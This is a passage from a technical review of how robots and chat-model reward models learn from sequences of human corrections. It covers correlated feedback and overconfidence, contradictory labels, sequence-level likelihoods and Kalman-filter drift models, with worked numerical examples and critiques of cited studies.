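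Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also separate overconfidence from bias. Suppose that a fifth of the ratings come from people under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a comforting reply. The average preference for such replies then rises by three percentage points, whatever the value of ρ. A correlation of 0.2 reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to 25 but does not change this rise. Similarly, if a person mistakenly drags the mug towards their own body on each of five pushes, discounting the pushes lowers the robot's confidence that the person wants the mug closer, but does not account for the possibility that the person never wanted this.

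### Later corrections lose their effect

Overconfidence also makes a learner harder to correct later. The simplest case is a learner that estimates a single reward weight. Its prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and it treats each correction as a reading of the true weight with noise of variance 1. After n readings it has an estimate m_n, and a new reading x changes this to

$$m_{n+1}=m_n+\frac{x-m_n}{n+2}$$

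Suppose the person gives a correction with a reading of +1 and the learner records it five times. The next correction then moves the estimate only 1/7 of the way to the new reading. If the learner had recorded the first correction once, the next one would move the estimate 1/3 of the way.

Counting five copies of +1 as independent also raises the estimate to 0.83, compared with 0.5 for a single reading. If the person then gives an independent correction of −1, the learner that counted five copies still has an estimate of 0.57, while the learner that counted one is at 0. It would take five such corrections to bring the first learner's estimate back to 0.

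People repeat themselves when a robot is slow to respond, so a slow robot may collect the most copies and then respond even less to the next correction. A learner that asks for help only when it is uncertain would also ask less often, because after five copies it computes a variance of 1/6 instead of 1/2. The Kalman filter's step shrinks in this way unless its designer allows for changes in the weights. The additive update stays responsive because its step is fixed, but five copies still move it five steps, and the person has to undo all of them.

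### Withdrawn corrections and contradictory labels

Suppose the same learner receives a reading of +1 and then one of −1, because the person has changed their mind and wants to withdraw the first correction. If the learner treats the readings as independent, the mean returns to 0 and the variance falls to 1/3. The learner is now fairly confident that the person is indifferent, although the person never expressed indifference. This happens because the variance depends only on the number of readings, so +1 and −1 reduce it as much as two readings of 0 would.

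The right answer depends on what the person meant by the second correction:

| Meaning of the second correction | Mean | Variance | Share of the gap that the next correction closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate reading of the same weight | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| It withdraws the first and adds nothing | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| It replaces the first | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

In the earlier mug example, opposite pushes cancelled because the robot had no candidate weight in the middle. If the candidates are instead −1, 0 and 1, all equally probable at first, readings of +1 and −1 raise the probability of 0 from 33% to 58%.

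The same thing happens with preference labels for chat models. If a person prefers reply A to reply B once and B to A another time, the likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model is σ(d)σ(−d), where d is the difference between the two rewards. This likelihood peaks at d = 0, so the reward model learns that the replies are equally good, and each further contradiction of this kind makes that peak sharper. But a person can sincerely give both labels. The dog trainers MacGlashan and colleagues studied tended to praise or punish the same step depending on what the dog had done before. A learner that knew this history could make sense of both labels, but without it the labels cancel out.

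*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often people contradict themselves in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chat replies. In 136 of 683 pairs (about 20%) where the same person scored nearly identical prompts and replies, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The median rate per person, however, was 56.4%. Both figures can hold only if people with many pairs were far more consistent than the typical person, or if the median leaves out people who never contradicted themselves.

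In 44 cases the prompt, reply and model were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of these to people having no real opinion. For example, one person scored a reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A learner that averages these scores as independent readings will rate the reply as mediocre with some confidence. They attributed another 14 cases to people judging by different standards each time, as when an evasive answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and then 54, four to problems such as careless reading, and one to a real but unsettled preference. The scores alone can't show whether a later rating was meant to replace an earlier one, and the classification has no category for deliberate revision.

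Contradictions may not average out either. Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a second dataset, in which people rated how harmful prompts were. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They leave open whether removing those raters would produce a better reward model.

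### A reply that is too long, then too short

A chat model writes a 400-word reply. The user asks for something shorter and gets 100 words. They answer "not that short", get 200 words and are satisfied. A learner that treats the two requests as independent might record a preference pair after each: 100 words over 400, then 200 words over 100.

Suppose the reward is a single weight multiplied by the number of words. The first pair contributes a difference of −300 words and the second +100, so the additive update makes the weight negative. A Bradley-Terry fit also gives a negative weight, about −0.45 per hundred words, and assigns a probability of only 39% to the user's most recent preference, for 200 words over 100. Under any negative weight, shorter replies always score higher and an empty reply scores highest, even though the user had just complained that a reply was too short.

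The independence assumption causes only part of the error. The user asked for something shorter than 400 words, but never said that they would rather have 100 words than 400, and "Not that short" makes it doubtful that they would. A learner that interpreted the two requests together would record only that the user preferred the 200-word reply they accepted to both of the others. With a linear reward, this changes little, because the differences in length are now −200 and +100 and the weight on length is still negative.

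A reward with an ideal length m does much better. If replies lose value the further they are from m, then 100 words can beat 400 only if m is below 250, and 200 can beat 100 only if m is above 150. Ignoring noise, the four combinations come out as follows:

| Form of the reward | Requests treated as independent | Requests read together |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed value per word | Shorter is always better | Shorter is always better |
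| An ideal length | Ideal between 150 and 250 words | Ideal between 150 and 300 words |

The independence assumption causes only the smaller error, which is wrongly excluding ideal lengths between 250 and 300 words. A user whose ideal is 280 words would send these messages, yet would prefer 400 words to 100. The much larger error, the preference for empty replies, comes from a reward that can't represent an ideal length. If a new method both models sequences and uses a more flexible reward, comparing it with an older method won't show which change helped.

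Length has distorted real reward models too, though in the opposite direction. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement of reinforcement learning from human feedback over supervised training. It attributes the problem mainly to reward models picking up biases towards length from the preference data.

### When corrections reveal more together

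Treating dependent corrections as independent can also make a learner underestimate its evidence. Suppose a person pushes a robot's arm twice, and the robot has to infer whether they want a new height or are only checking that the arm gives way. Someone who wants a new height pushes twice in the same direction, while someone who is checking pushes the arm one way and then puts it back. If the first push is equally likely to be up or down in both cases, each push on its own has a likelihood ratio of 1. Multiplying the ratios as if the pushes were independent also gives 1, which favours neither explanation, even though the two directions together show which one is correct.

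The design effect can fall below 1 when errors are negatively correlated, as when a person overshoots with one correction and tends to undershoot with the next. The errors then partly cancel. With ρ = −0.5, two corrections have a design effect of 0.5 and are as informative as four independent ones.

When one correction compensates for another, the two together can also be stronger evidence than the product of their separate likelihood ratios suggests. In the grocery-bag task, suppose a learner judges the first push, which squeezes the bag, to be half as probable if the person cares about the bag's shape as if they don't, and the second push, which restores the shape, to be nine times as probable. Starting from even odds, multiplying these ratios gives odds of 4.5 to 1 that the person cares, or 82%. But anyone would have had to steer around the obstacle, so the first push is equally probable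 either way. Its ratio should be 1, which makes the odds 9 to 1, or 90%. Discounting both pushes with ρ = 0.5 lowers the estimate to 73%, further from 90%.

So a learner needs to work out how each correction is related to the one before it. Giving less weight to every correction that follows another won't prevent these errors.

### How far a wrong model can move the estimate

Independence is one of many false assumptions a learner may make about people. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They measured the model's error with KL divergence and the reward error as the squared distance between the inferred and true weights.

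They first proved that for any task with continuous actions and any set of observed actions, they could construct a person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the learner's model but whose true weights are far from the inferred ones. The squared error exceeds half its largest possible value. The construction is contrived, because it changes the person's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data.

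Their second theorem excludes such cases. It assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the weights, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount c everywhere. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as a weight increases, a further increase can't make it attractive again. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\right]$$

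where θ̃ is the learner's estimate, θ* the estimate it would reach with the correct model, π* the person's actual behaviour and π̃ the learner's model of it. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in small grid worlds and in the game Lunar Lander, with both simulated biases and human data. Small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward. They also describe a simple navigation problem in which the concavity assumption fails.

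The theorem concerns actions that depend on the current state, but it can cover sequences of corrections if the state includes the earlier ones. Suppose the learner's model is correct on average for each robot behaviour and its only error is ignoring earlier corrections. The divergence on the right-hand side then equals the average information that earlier corrections give about the next one, beyond what θ and the robot's behaviour already provide. If that amount is small and the concavity assumption holds, the independence assumption can't change the estimate much.

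Counting dependent corrections as independent can make a learner overconfident even when its estimate is unaffected. If the only data are five copies of one correction, the best-fitting weights are the same as for a single copy, but the learner's stated uncertainty is far too small. A test that compares only the learned weights with the true ones would not detect this overconfidence.

### Dependence in real data

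A footnote in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains why InstructGPT's reward model overfitted when its developers shuffled comparisons that came from the same ranking. If a person ranks nine replies, each reply appears in eight pairs, so the model trains on the same text eight times in a single pass through the data. Grouping the pairs by prompt and averaging over them gave much better accuracy on validation data.

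The averaging is a rough remedy, however, because it gives a ranking of nine replies the same total weight as a ranking of four. Nine replies can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a full ranking of them carries at most as much information as 18.5 yes-or-no answers, while a ranking of four carries at most as much as 4.6. Counting the ranking of nine as 36 separate comparisons still exaggerates the evidence.

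Ratings of messages in the same conversation also depend on one another. Zeng, Arbour and colleagues used the OpenAssistant dataset in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025). The dataset contains 81,937 messages, written and rated by people, in 9,808 branching conversations. The researchers hid some of the ratings at random, with a probability that depended on the text, then estimated the average scores for quality, creativity, humour and toxicity. They calculated confidence intervals twice, once treating messages as independent and once using cluster-robust methods, which allow for any dependence within a conversation.

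When the chance of a missing rating depended on the conversation so far, the cluster-robust intervals were at least 10% wider than those that assumed independence. In a simpler analysis, where that chance depended only on the message and the conversation's language, the cluster-robust interval for humour included the true average, but the interval that assumed independence did not. A single miss is weak evidence, since even a correct 95% interval misses one time in twenty. But in simulations by Zeng and colleagues, only the cluster-robust intervals included the true value as often as they should.

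An interval that is 10% wider corresponds to a design effect of 1.21. With about eight messages per conversation, that would require a ρ of only about 0.03 if all conversations were the same size. The dependence is therefore modest at this lower limit. It is also dependence between message ratings, which aren't necessarily meant as corrections.

Dependence can be much stronger among conversations from the same user. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied whether people stop writing after a chat model refuses a request. The study relied on a model sometimes refusing and sometimes answering nearly identical prompts. Much of the data came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations that identifies users by their scrambled internet addresses. In the largest group Kireyev analysed, 92.9% of 36,410 conversations came from addresses that appeared more than once.

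For GPT-3.5-turbo, refusals seemed to make users 8.2 percentage points more likely to continue. Treating conversations as independent gave a 95% confidence interval from 6.0 to 10.3 points. When Kireyev allowed for dependence among conversations from the same user, the interval widened to −5.9 to 22.2 points, which includes zero. The standard error was 6.55 times as large, a design effect of about 43, so the 29,936 conversations carried about as much information as 700 independent ones.

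The simple formula for the design effect would not have predicted this increase. The 10,130 users had about three conversations each, and if each had exactly three, the design effect couldn't exceed 3 even if ρ were 1. A small number of very active users, or of conversations with unusual weight in the estimate, must account for most of the increase. The change was slight in other groups, such as GPT-4o with ordinary traffic, where the interval became only about 16% wider. Across the nine WildChat groups in the main analysis, seven effects looked significant when independence was assumed, and five remained significant after accounting for dependence.

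The behavior of the GPT-3.5-turbo users resembles repeated correction. After a refusal, 78% of their non-empty replies repeated or escalated the request. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the apparent effect shrank to 1.9 points, with an interval that included zero. A reward learner that treated every retry as a separate preference would give the most weight to a few persistent people.

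None of these studies estimates how strongly one person's corrections depend on one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk don't estimate this either, and the values of ρ in their audit framework are illustrations. They write that the intraclass correlation among annotators in preference training "has not been directly measured", and that the available datasets don't reliably identify who gave each rating. Estimating ρ for corrections would require records that link each correction to a person and preserve the order of the corrections.

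## How can a robot learn from a whole sequence of corrections at once?

A learner can avoid some of these errors by comparing the whole series of corrections with other series the person could have given. Li and colleagues developed such a method for their grocery-bag task. Two robot arms are carrying a full bag towards a wet part of the table, but its owner wants it on the dry side, clear of a hat and some cabinets. The owner can move only one arm at a time, so the first push squeezes the bag and the second restores its shape.

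### Scoring a sequence of pushes

The method bends the robot's path after each push, as the standard approach does, but lets the bends accumulate. If ξ_R⁰ is the robot's original plan and a_i is the force of the i-th push, then

$$\xi_H^1=\xi_R^0+\mu A^{-1}a_1,\qquad \xi_H^i=\xi_H^{i-1}+\mu A^{-1}a_i$$

where μ and A again set how far the path bends and how smoothly. Each path contains everything the person has changed so far. Because the bends simply add up, the last path depends on the total of the pushes and not on their order. The order affects only the paths in between.

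Li and colleagues then give the sequence of K pushes a score, which they call its accumulated evidence:

$$D(\xi_H^1,\dots,\xi_H^K;\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha^{K-i}R(\xi_H^i;\theta)-\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lVert a_i\rVert^2$$

The first sum counts the reward of the path after every push, with less weight on earlier paths. With three pushes and α set to 0.5, the weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1. Including the earlier paths assumes that people care about the states they put the robot in along the way, and wouldn't crush the groceries just to save a push. The second sum subtracts the effort of pushing, multiplied by γ, because people don't usually make pointless corrections.

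As in the model of a single push, better sequences are exponentially more probable:

$$P(\xi_H^1,\dots,\xi_H^K\mid\xi_R^0,\theta)=\frac{\exp D(\xi_H^1,\dots,\xi_H^K;\theta)}{Z_K(\theta)}$$

The normaliser Z_K(θ) adds up exp D over every possible sequence of K corrections, which makes the probabilities total one.

### Where the dependence enters

The score D is a sum, so exp D is a product with one factor for each push, as it would be if the pushes were independent. The normaliser doesn't split into factors this way, because each path starts from the one before, so the first push determines which paths the second can reach. If the person could choose each path freely, the normaliser would split too, and the likelihood would be a product of one-push likelihoods.

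With two pushes, let f₁ and f₂ be their contributions to D. The probability of the first path is then

$$P(\xi_H^1\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{f_1(\xi_H^1)}\,V(\xi_H^1)}{Z_2(\theta)},\qquad V(\xi_H^1)=\int e^{f_2(\xi_H^1,\,\xi_H^2)}\,d\xi_H^2$$

V adds up the value of everything the person could do next, so a first push that does some damage can still be quite probable if a good second push can follow it. The one-push likelihood does not include V.

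The probability of the second path, given the first, is e^{f₂}/V. It depends on the first push only through the path that push produced. If the robot follows the bent path, the two corrections are still conditionally independent given the robot's current behaviour, because the first affects the second only through that behaviour. The method does drop the assumption that people judge each push by its immediate result. It models a person who plans ahead, but has no term for habit, tiredness or a change of mind.

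### The two pushes in numbers

Suppose the robot has two candidate rewards for the grocery task. The careless reward is the bag's progress towards the dry side, and the careful reward is that progress minus 1.5 times the amount of squeezing.

| Path | Progress | Squeeze | Careful reward | Careless reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First push only | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Both pushes | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

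A learner that considers each push separately compares it with doing nothing at that moment. Leaving effort aside, the first push has a probability of 0.38 under the careful reward:

$$\frac{e^{-0.5}}{e^{-0.5}+e^{0}}\approx0.38$$

The first push has a probability of 0.73 under the careless reward. The second has a probability of 0.92 under the careful reward and 0.73 under the careless one. Multiplying the two pushes' probabilities under each reward gives 0.35 for careful and 0.53 for careless, so a learner that started with even odds now assigns a 60% probability to the owner not caring about the bag.

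The sequence model instead compares three plans: never pushing, stopping after the first push, and making both pushes. With α at 0.5, the scores are as follows. (If the owner stops after one push, the squeezed path counts at both steps.)

| Plan | Careful score | Careless score |
|---|---|---|
| Never push | 0 | 0 |
| Stop after the first push | −0.75 | 1.5 |
| Make both pushes | 1.75 | 2.5 |

The plan the owner followed has a likelihood of 0.80 under the careful reward and 0.69 under the careless one, so the careful reward is now slightly more probable, at 54%. The second push has the same probability as before, 0.92 under the careful reward and 0.73 under the careless one. The result changes only because the first push becomes more probable, rising from 0.38 to 0.86 under the careful reward and from 0.73 to 0.94 under the careless one.

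The evidence for the careful reward is weak. A careless owner would probably have made both pushes too, because the second one also moves the bag forward, but would have been more likely than a careful owner to stop halfway.

### Replacing the normaliser by the best sequence

The sum over all possible sequences is too large to compute for real robot arms. Li and colleagues keep only its largest term. If D*_K(θ) is the best score that any sequence of K corrections could reach under θ, then

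$$P(\xi_H^1,\dots,\xi_H^K\mid\xi_R^0,\theta)\approx\exp\left(D(\xi_H^1,\dots,\xi_H^K;\theta)-D_K^*(\theta)\right)$$

The likelihood now measures how far the person's corrections fell short of the best possible sequence. If all candidates start out equally probable, the most probable θ after the corrections is the one that gives the smallest shortfall. The effort the person actually spent is the same for every θ, so it cancels. Effort therefore affects the result only through the best possible sequence.

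In the two-push example, this approximation gives both rewards a likelihood of 1, because making both pushes is the best plan under either one. This tie is still better than the result of applying the approximation to each push separately, which is 0.61 for careful and 1 for careless. The careful reward gets the lower likelihood because the first push alone is worse than doing nothing for someone who cares about the bag.

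To break the tie, the comparison must include an option that a careless owner would have preferred. Suppose the owner could have pushed the first arm a second time, reaching a progress of 3 and a squeeze of 2. This would score 3.5 under the careless reward, one point more than what the owner did, so the likelihood of careless falls to 0.37 while careful stays at 1. The robot is now 73% sure that the owner is careful. The learner that considers pushes separately now favours careful too, but only at 62%. How much the sequence model helps therefore depends on both what the person did and what else they could have done.

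Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, proved that the error of this approximation disappears as people come closer to always choosing the best option. They also found that with noisier people it can be less accurate than averaging over randomly sampled trajectories. In their simplest example, a robot has to tell whether a person wants a cup horizontal or vertical from the angle at which they hold it. If the person holds it exactly horizontal, the probability of "horizontal" should rise from 50% to 95%, using the paper's formulas and a noise setting of 1. Using only the best option gives 83%, and leaving out the normaliser gives 3%. Using only the best option ignores how steeply the reward falls on either side of it. Here the "horizontal" reward falls five times as steeply as the "vertical" one, so a person who wants the cup horizontal would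 be much more likely to hold it close to that angle.

Their alternative, Double Metropolis-Hastings, avoids computing the normaliser. Ordinary Metropolis-Hastings explores the possible weights in small random steps. From the current θ it proposes a nearby θ′, then accepts or rejects the step according to how probable θ′ is compared with θ, which normally requires both normalisers. The double version also generates an artificial sequence c′ from the model of a person with weights θ′. If c is the real sequence and noise is at the standard level, it accepts the step with probability

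$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{P(\theta')}{P(\theta)}\cdot\frac{\exp\left[D(c;\theta')+D(c';\theta)\right]}{\exp\left[D(c;\theta)+D(c';\theta')\right]}\right\}$$

The normalisers appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. In effect, θ′ is favoured for scoring the real sequence highly but penalised if it scores artificial sequences just as highly. In the cup example, this method took 20% longer than the simpler approximations for the same number of steps. It is also exact only in the limit, because generating the artificial sequence requires a second round of random sampling.

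### Searching offline and updating online

Finding D*_K(θ) requires choosing both the moments at which the person would push, which are discrete time steps, and the force of each push, which can vary continuously. Li and colleagues' algorithm draws K moments at random, skipping combinations it has already tried, and then adjusts the forces by following the gradient of the score. It repeats this for a fixed number of attempts and keeps the best result.

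The best score, D*, depends only on the robot's original plan, the candidate weights and the method's settings, not on the person's actual pushes, so a designer can compute a library of these scores in advance. During the task, the robot bends its path after each push, computes D for each candidate θ and looks up the matching D*. It then combines the resulting likelihoods with the prior and plans a new path.

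After the first push, a robot using the sequence model applies the library entry for K = 1 and interprets the push much as it would under the standard method. It can draw the same wrong conclusion about the bag. When the second push arrives, the robot computes a likelihood for the pair and reinterprets the first push. A robot that replans immediately could act on the mistake before then.

The search takes more computation as the problem grows. Four pushes within 50 time steps can be timed in 230,300 ways. If the reward has four features and each weight can take ten values, there are 10,000 candidates for θ, and each needs its own search for every number of pushes. A new starting plan requires a new library. The random search can also miss the best sequence, which makes D* too low and the likelihood for that θ too high. These errors don't cancel, because the search may come closer to the best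 sequence for one candidate than for another.

### Learning from the final path only

A simpler way to avoid misreading the first push is to wait until the person has finished and compare only the final path with the original plan, using the one-push likelihood. This treats the whole series as one correction, much as Shivaswamy and Joachims did with chains of searches. Several small pushes that add up to one large push count once, and a side effect that the person fully repaired doesn't influence the result. In the two-push example, comparing the three possible end states gives likelihoods of 0.82 for careful and 0.67 for careless, so using only the final path works at least as well as the sequence model. The two methods are closely related, because when α is 0 the sequence score also includes only the reward of the last path, though it still subtracts the effort of every push.

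Li and colleagues see two drawbacks. The robot learns nothing during the task, when the person most needs it to, and the final path may not show what the person wants if they couldn't fix everything. In the grocery task, someone who can move only one arm at a time may leave a path where the robot keeps the right distance from the obstacle only in some places and holds the bag properly only in others.

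### Tests with people

Li and colleagues tested all three learners on two tasks. In the first, 15 people used the arrow keys in a web browser to steer simulated robots that were heading for the wrong goal. The reward also included avoiding a danger zone, keeping the path short and, with two robots, staying in formation. The sequence model identified the intended reward most accurately, both with one robot and with two. With one robot, the final path was about as informative, since people could correct the robot almost perfectly. With two robots, people could steer only one at a time, and learning from the final path became much less accurate.

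In the second task, nine people physically guided two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries, five times each. The robot had to choose among three candidate rewards.

| Learner | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 82% | 22 points |
| Final path only | 53% | 13 points |
| Each correction separately | 31% | 27 points |

These percentages correspond to 37, 24 and 14 of the 45 trials. Guessing among the three rewards would be right in about 15. The learner that treated corrections as independent wasn't guessing, but it misread the pushes that squeezed or stretched the bag, so it sometimes favoured the right reward at first and then moved away from it as more corrections arrived. With the sequence model, the right reward stayed ahead of the other two.

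Nine people is a small sample, but the differences are large. By a rough calculation from the published standard deviations, the sequence model is about four standard errors ahead of the independent learner and about three ahead of final-path learning. The bigger doubt is how far the result extends beyond this task.

The researchers assigned the participants' preferences. They explained which features mattered most, showed each participant a trajectory that the preferred reward would produce, and told them to make the robot behave as well as possible with as little effort as possible. The researchers therefore knew the right answer, but they had also told people to act the way the sequence score assumes they do. People at home may have vaguer preferences and plan their pushes less carefully. They may also want something that none of the three candidates describes, and the robot would still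 have to pick one.

Li and colleagues' comparison also measured only whether the robot identified the right reward. It didn't test whether the robot's stated confidence was justified, or whether people would have needed fewer corrections from a robot that learned this way. The comparison changed the accumulating paths, the weight on intermediate paths and the joint normaliser all at once, and it didn't include the older remedy of updating only the feature that changed most.

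Hoegerman and Losey provide a second comparison with real people. Ten participants, eight of whom had worked with robots before, corrected an arm that was pushing a box, pressing a button while avoiding an obstacle, or offering someone coffee and then moving away. Each person taught three different sets of weights per task, after watching the ideal motion for each. Hoegerman and Losey then inferred the weights from the recorded corrections with several methods, once treating the corrections as independent and once as linked. The linked version, which penalized larger changes from one corrected path to the next, estimated the weights with less error. They also observed that people often seemed to be fixing mistakes in their previous correction.

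This is useful support, since the tasks involved one arm and didn't force people to squeeze anything before they could improve it. But the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper reports F(1,29) = 10.1 with p < .001, but that F value with those degrees of freedom gives a p of about 0.0035. The 29 degrees of freedom also match 30 combinations of person and task, so the test seems to treat three tasks by the same person as three independent observations. The result may well hold up if each of the ten people is treated as a single unit, but it would be less certain. Losey also co-wrote both papers, so the study is not an independent replication.

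### Settings that change the answer

The designer has to set α, γ, μ and A by hand, and the choice can decide what the robot learns. In the two-push example, suppose the owner minds squeezing much more, so that the careful reward is progress minus 4 times the squeezing. With α at 0.5, the likelihoods are 0.62 for careful and 0.69 for careless, so the sequence model wrongly favors careless. The first path looks so bad to this owner that even a complete repair doesn't make up for it. With α at 0.1, the likelihoods are 0.84 for careful and 0.67 for careless, and the model gets it right. Considering the pushes separately would be far worse, with likelihoods of 0.05 for careful and 0.53 for careless. A low α therefore helps when people have to pass through a bad state, but it also discards more of the information in the intermediate paths.

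The matrix A matters because the robot never sees the whole path the person has in mind. Zhang and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, compared ways of extending one corrected point to the rest of the path. One choice of A moves only that point. Another spreads the change evenly back to the fixed start and end, and a third spreads it over a neighbourhood whose width the designer can adjust. Spreading the change widely improved learning in simulated scenes with few objects, but it could mislead the robot in cluttered ones, because bending the path away from one object also changes its distance from others. When corrections accumulate, such an error carries over into every later path.

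The offline search also simplifies the robot's behavior by modeling K human pushes on a path that changes only by bending. The working robot replans after each inference, so the second push may respond to a new plan that the search left out. If the robot has already repaired the squeezed bag by itself, for example, the person has no reason to push again. The standard one-push method compares each push with the plan the person actually sees, and the sequence model partly loses that advantage.

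The score also doesn't account for corrections that the person takes back. If someone tries a low path and then restores the old one, the low path still adds its discounted reward to the score. Weights that favour low paths therefore score higher, even though the person saw the low path and rejected it.

### Later work

Hoegerman and Losey's paper is the only direct successor that compares linked with independent corrections, and no other laboratory appears to have repeated the grocery-bag experiment. Most later methods went back to single corrections. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) store each correction separately, as a pair containing the robot's original trajectory and the person's change to it. They train a neural network to score what the person did higher than nearby alternatives.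 Unlike the sequence model, their method doesn't need a fixed list of features, but it doesn't represent one correction as preparation for another.

A kind of foresight does appear in medical robotics. In Raina, Balakuntala and colleagues (2024), in *Coaching a Robotic Sonographer*, an expert corrects a robot that is learning to take ultrasound images. The probability of a correction there depends on the long-term reward the robot can expect after it:

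$$P(a_c\mid s,a_r)\propto e^{Q(s,\,a_r+a_c)}$$

where a_r is the robot's action, a_c the expert's correction, and Q the expected total reward if the robot then continues in its usual way. This can make a temporarily harmful push probable if the robot would repair the damage itself. It doesn't take into account that the expert may be about to repair it. In practice, the researchers replace Q with the reward of a corrected trajectory. Coaching increased the number of high-quality images by 74.5% in tests on artificial body parts, but the experiment wasn't designed to show whether linking the corrections would have helped.

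Another way to deal with side effects is to change how people give corrections. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, the robot's motion stays fixed while the person moves objects in a virtual scene, so no movement of the arm can have an unintended effect. The researchers tested this with a laptop that the robot should avoid and a harmless cup beside it. No model could use traces of the arm moving away to identify which object mattered. When the traces showed the laptop moving instead, one model learned to avoid it. The researchers generated all the traces themselves, so the test doesn't show whether people would choose to correct the scene this way. Their review of correction methods includes none that models a sequence jointly.

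One reason for the limited uptake may be that sequences are hard to model. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald analysed only first corrections in the placing task "to keep the problem tractable". The two-robot case, where learning from the final path did worst, also remains largely open. Mattson (2026) writes in *Multi-Robot Learning from Human Feedback* that researchers have mostly studied corrections with a single robot and have yet to extend the methods fully to teams.

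## How can a learner tell a change of mind from noise or an accident?

The sequence model fits one fixed set of reward weights to everything a person does, so it can't represent a change of mind. Suppose someone has taught a robot arm to carry mugs low, and one day pushes the arm up. If they now prefer mugs to travel higher, the robot should change its weight on closeness to the table. If their hand slipped, it should change almost nothing. If they were pulling the mug towards themselves and lifted it by accident, it should change only its weight on distance from the person. If they had noticed a child's hand on the table, which the robot has no feature for, none of its weights can explain the push.

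### Wishes that drift

The Kalman filter that Losey and O'Malley built for corrections allows for changing wishes. Its transition model lets the weights move a little between one correction and the next:

$$\theta^t\mid\theta^{t-1}\;\sim\;\mathcal{N}(\theta^{t-1},\,M)$$

Its observation model treats the features of the corrected path as a noisy reading of the features of the best path, ξ_*, under the person's current weights:

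$$\Phi(\xi_h^t)=\Phi(\xi_*(\theta^t))+n^t,\qquad n^t\sim\mathcal{N}(0,N)$$

M is the variance of the drift and N the variance of the noise. The filter keeps an estimate of the weights and a covariance matrix P, which records how uncertain that estimate is. After each correction it computes a gain K and updates both:

$$K^t=(P^t+M)H^\top\left[H(P^t+M)H^\top+N\right]^{-1}$$

$$\hat\theta^{t+1}=\hat\theta^t+K^t\left[\Phi(\xi_h^t)-\Phi(\xi_r^t)\right],\qquad P^{t+1}=(I-K^tH)(P^t+M)$$

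H measures how much the features of the best path change when the weights change. If a laptop is far from the arm's route, changing the weight on avoiding laptops doesn't change the route. H is then close to zero for that weight, and a correction teaches the robot almost nothing about it.

With a single weight and H equal to 1, the gain is the share of the gap between estimate and reading that a correction closes. If the noise variance is 1 and the drift variance is 0.1, the gain settles near 0.27, and a correction from ten corrections ago then has about 4% of the influence of the latest. Without drift, the gain falls towards zero. If a person gives twenty corrections with a reading of +1 and then switches to −1, a filter without drift that starts from a prior with mean 0 and variance 1 needs twenty of the new corrections to bring its estimate back to 0. With drift and the same prior, the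 estimate passes 0 on the third.

The drawback is that the filter's variance stays at 0.27 however long the person goes on, and a single slip of the hand moves the estimate 27% of the way toward the mistaken correction. The gain in this example doesn't depend on the corrections' values, so the filter responds to a slip exactly as it does to a change of mind. Only later corrections can distinguish the two. If the noise is independent, an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one because the error doesn't recur, whereas drift produces no such rebound. With a long enough record, a designer could use this pattern to estimate the variances of the noise and the drift instead of guessing them.

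Losey and O'Malley use drift to model small changes in a person who may "unintentionally alter" their preferences and who doesn't know exactly what they want. With a drift variance of 0.1, a jump from +1 to −1 between two corrections would be more than six standard deviations. For deliberate reversals, a better transition model would keep the weights fixed most of the time and occasionally allow a large jump.

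Their simulations didn't test drift either, because the simulated person's weights stayed at +1 for one feature and −1 for another. A robot carried coffee past a laptop and across a table in 48 arrangements of start position, laptop and table. The filter reached the right weights faster than the preference perceptron, even though Losey and O'Malley set the perceptron's step at each round to the filter's average gain. A third robot also chose which arrangement to show next, picking the one that would leave the least uncertainty whatever the person did. Its advantage was greatest when its estimate of one weight was already good and its estimate of the other was poor.

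Developers of chat models could build the same kind of forgetting into reward-model training by multiplying the log-likelihood of each preference pair by a factor that shrinks with age:

$$\sum_i\gamma^{T-t_i}\log\sigma\left(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\right)$$

Here t_i is the time of the pair, T is the present and γ is slightly below 1. If one pair arrives per time step and γ is 0.99, the whole history weighs about as much as 100 new pairs. But a pair's age is a poor sign that the user has withdrawn the request. If training also pulls the reward model towards a starting point, a lasting wish that a user mentioned once fades as fast as a request they took back.

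### Errors that persist

The filter drops the assumption that wishes are fixed, but it still assumes that errors are independent, because it draws new noise n^t for each correction. Losey and O'Malley's simulated people violate this assumption. They move only one point of the path towards where they want it, so each correction falls short of the intended path, and the error is always towards the robot's current plan. The filter still learned faster than the perceptron, but the simulations measured only the error in the weights and the quality of the resulting paths. They did not test whether the filter's uncertainty estimates were accurate.

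Engineers who track aircraft or ships have a standard remedy for errors that persist, which is to make the error part of the hidden state. Let y(t) be a reading of a single weight θ, and let

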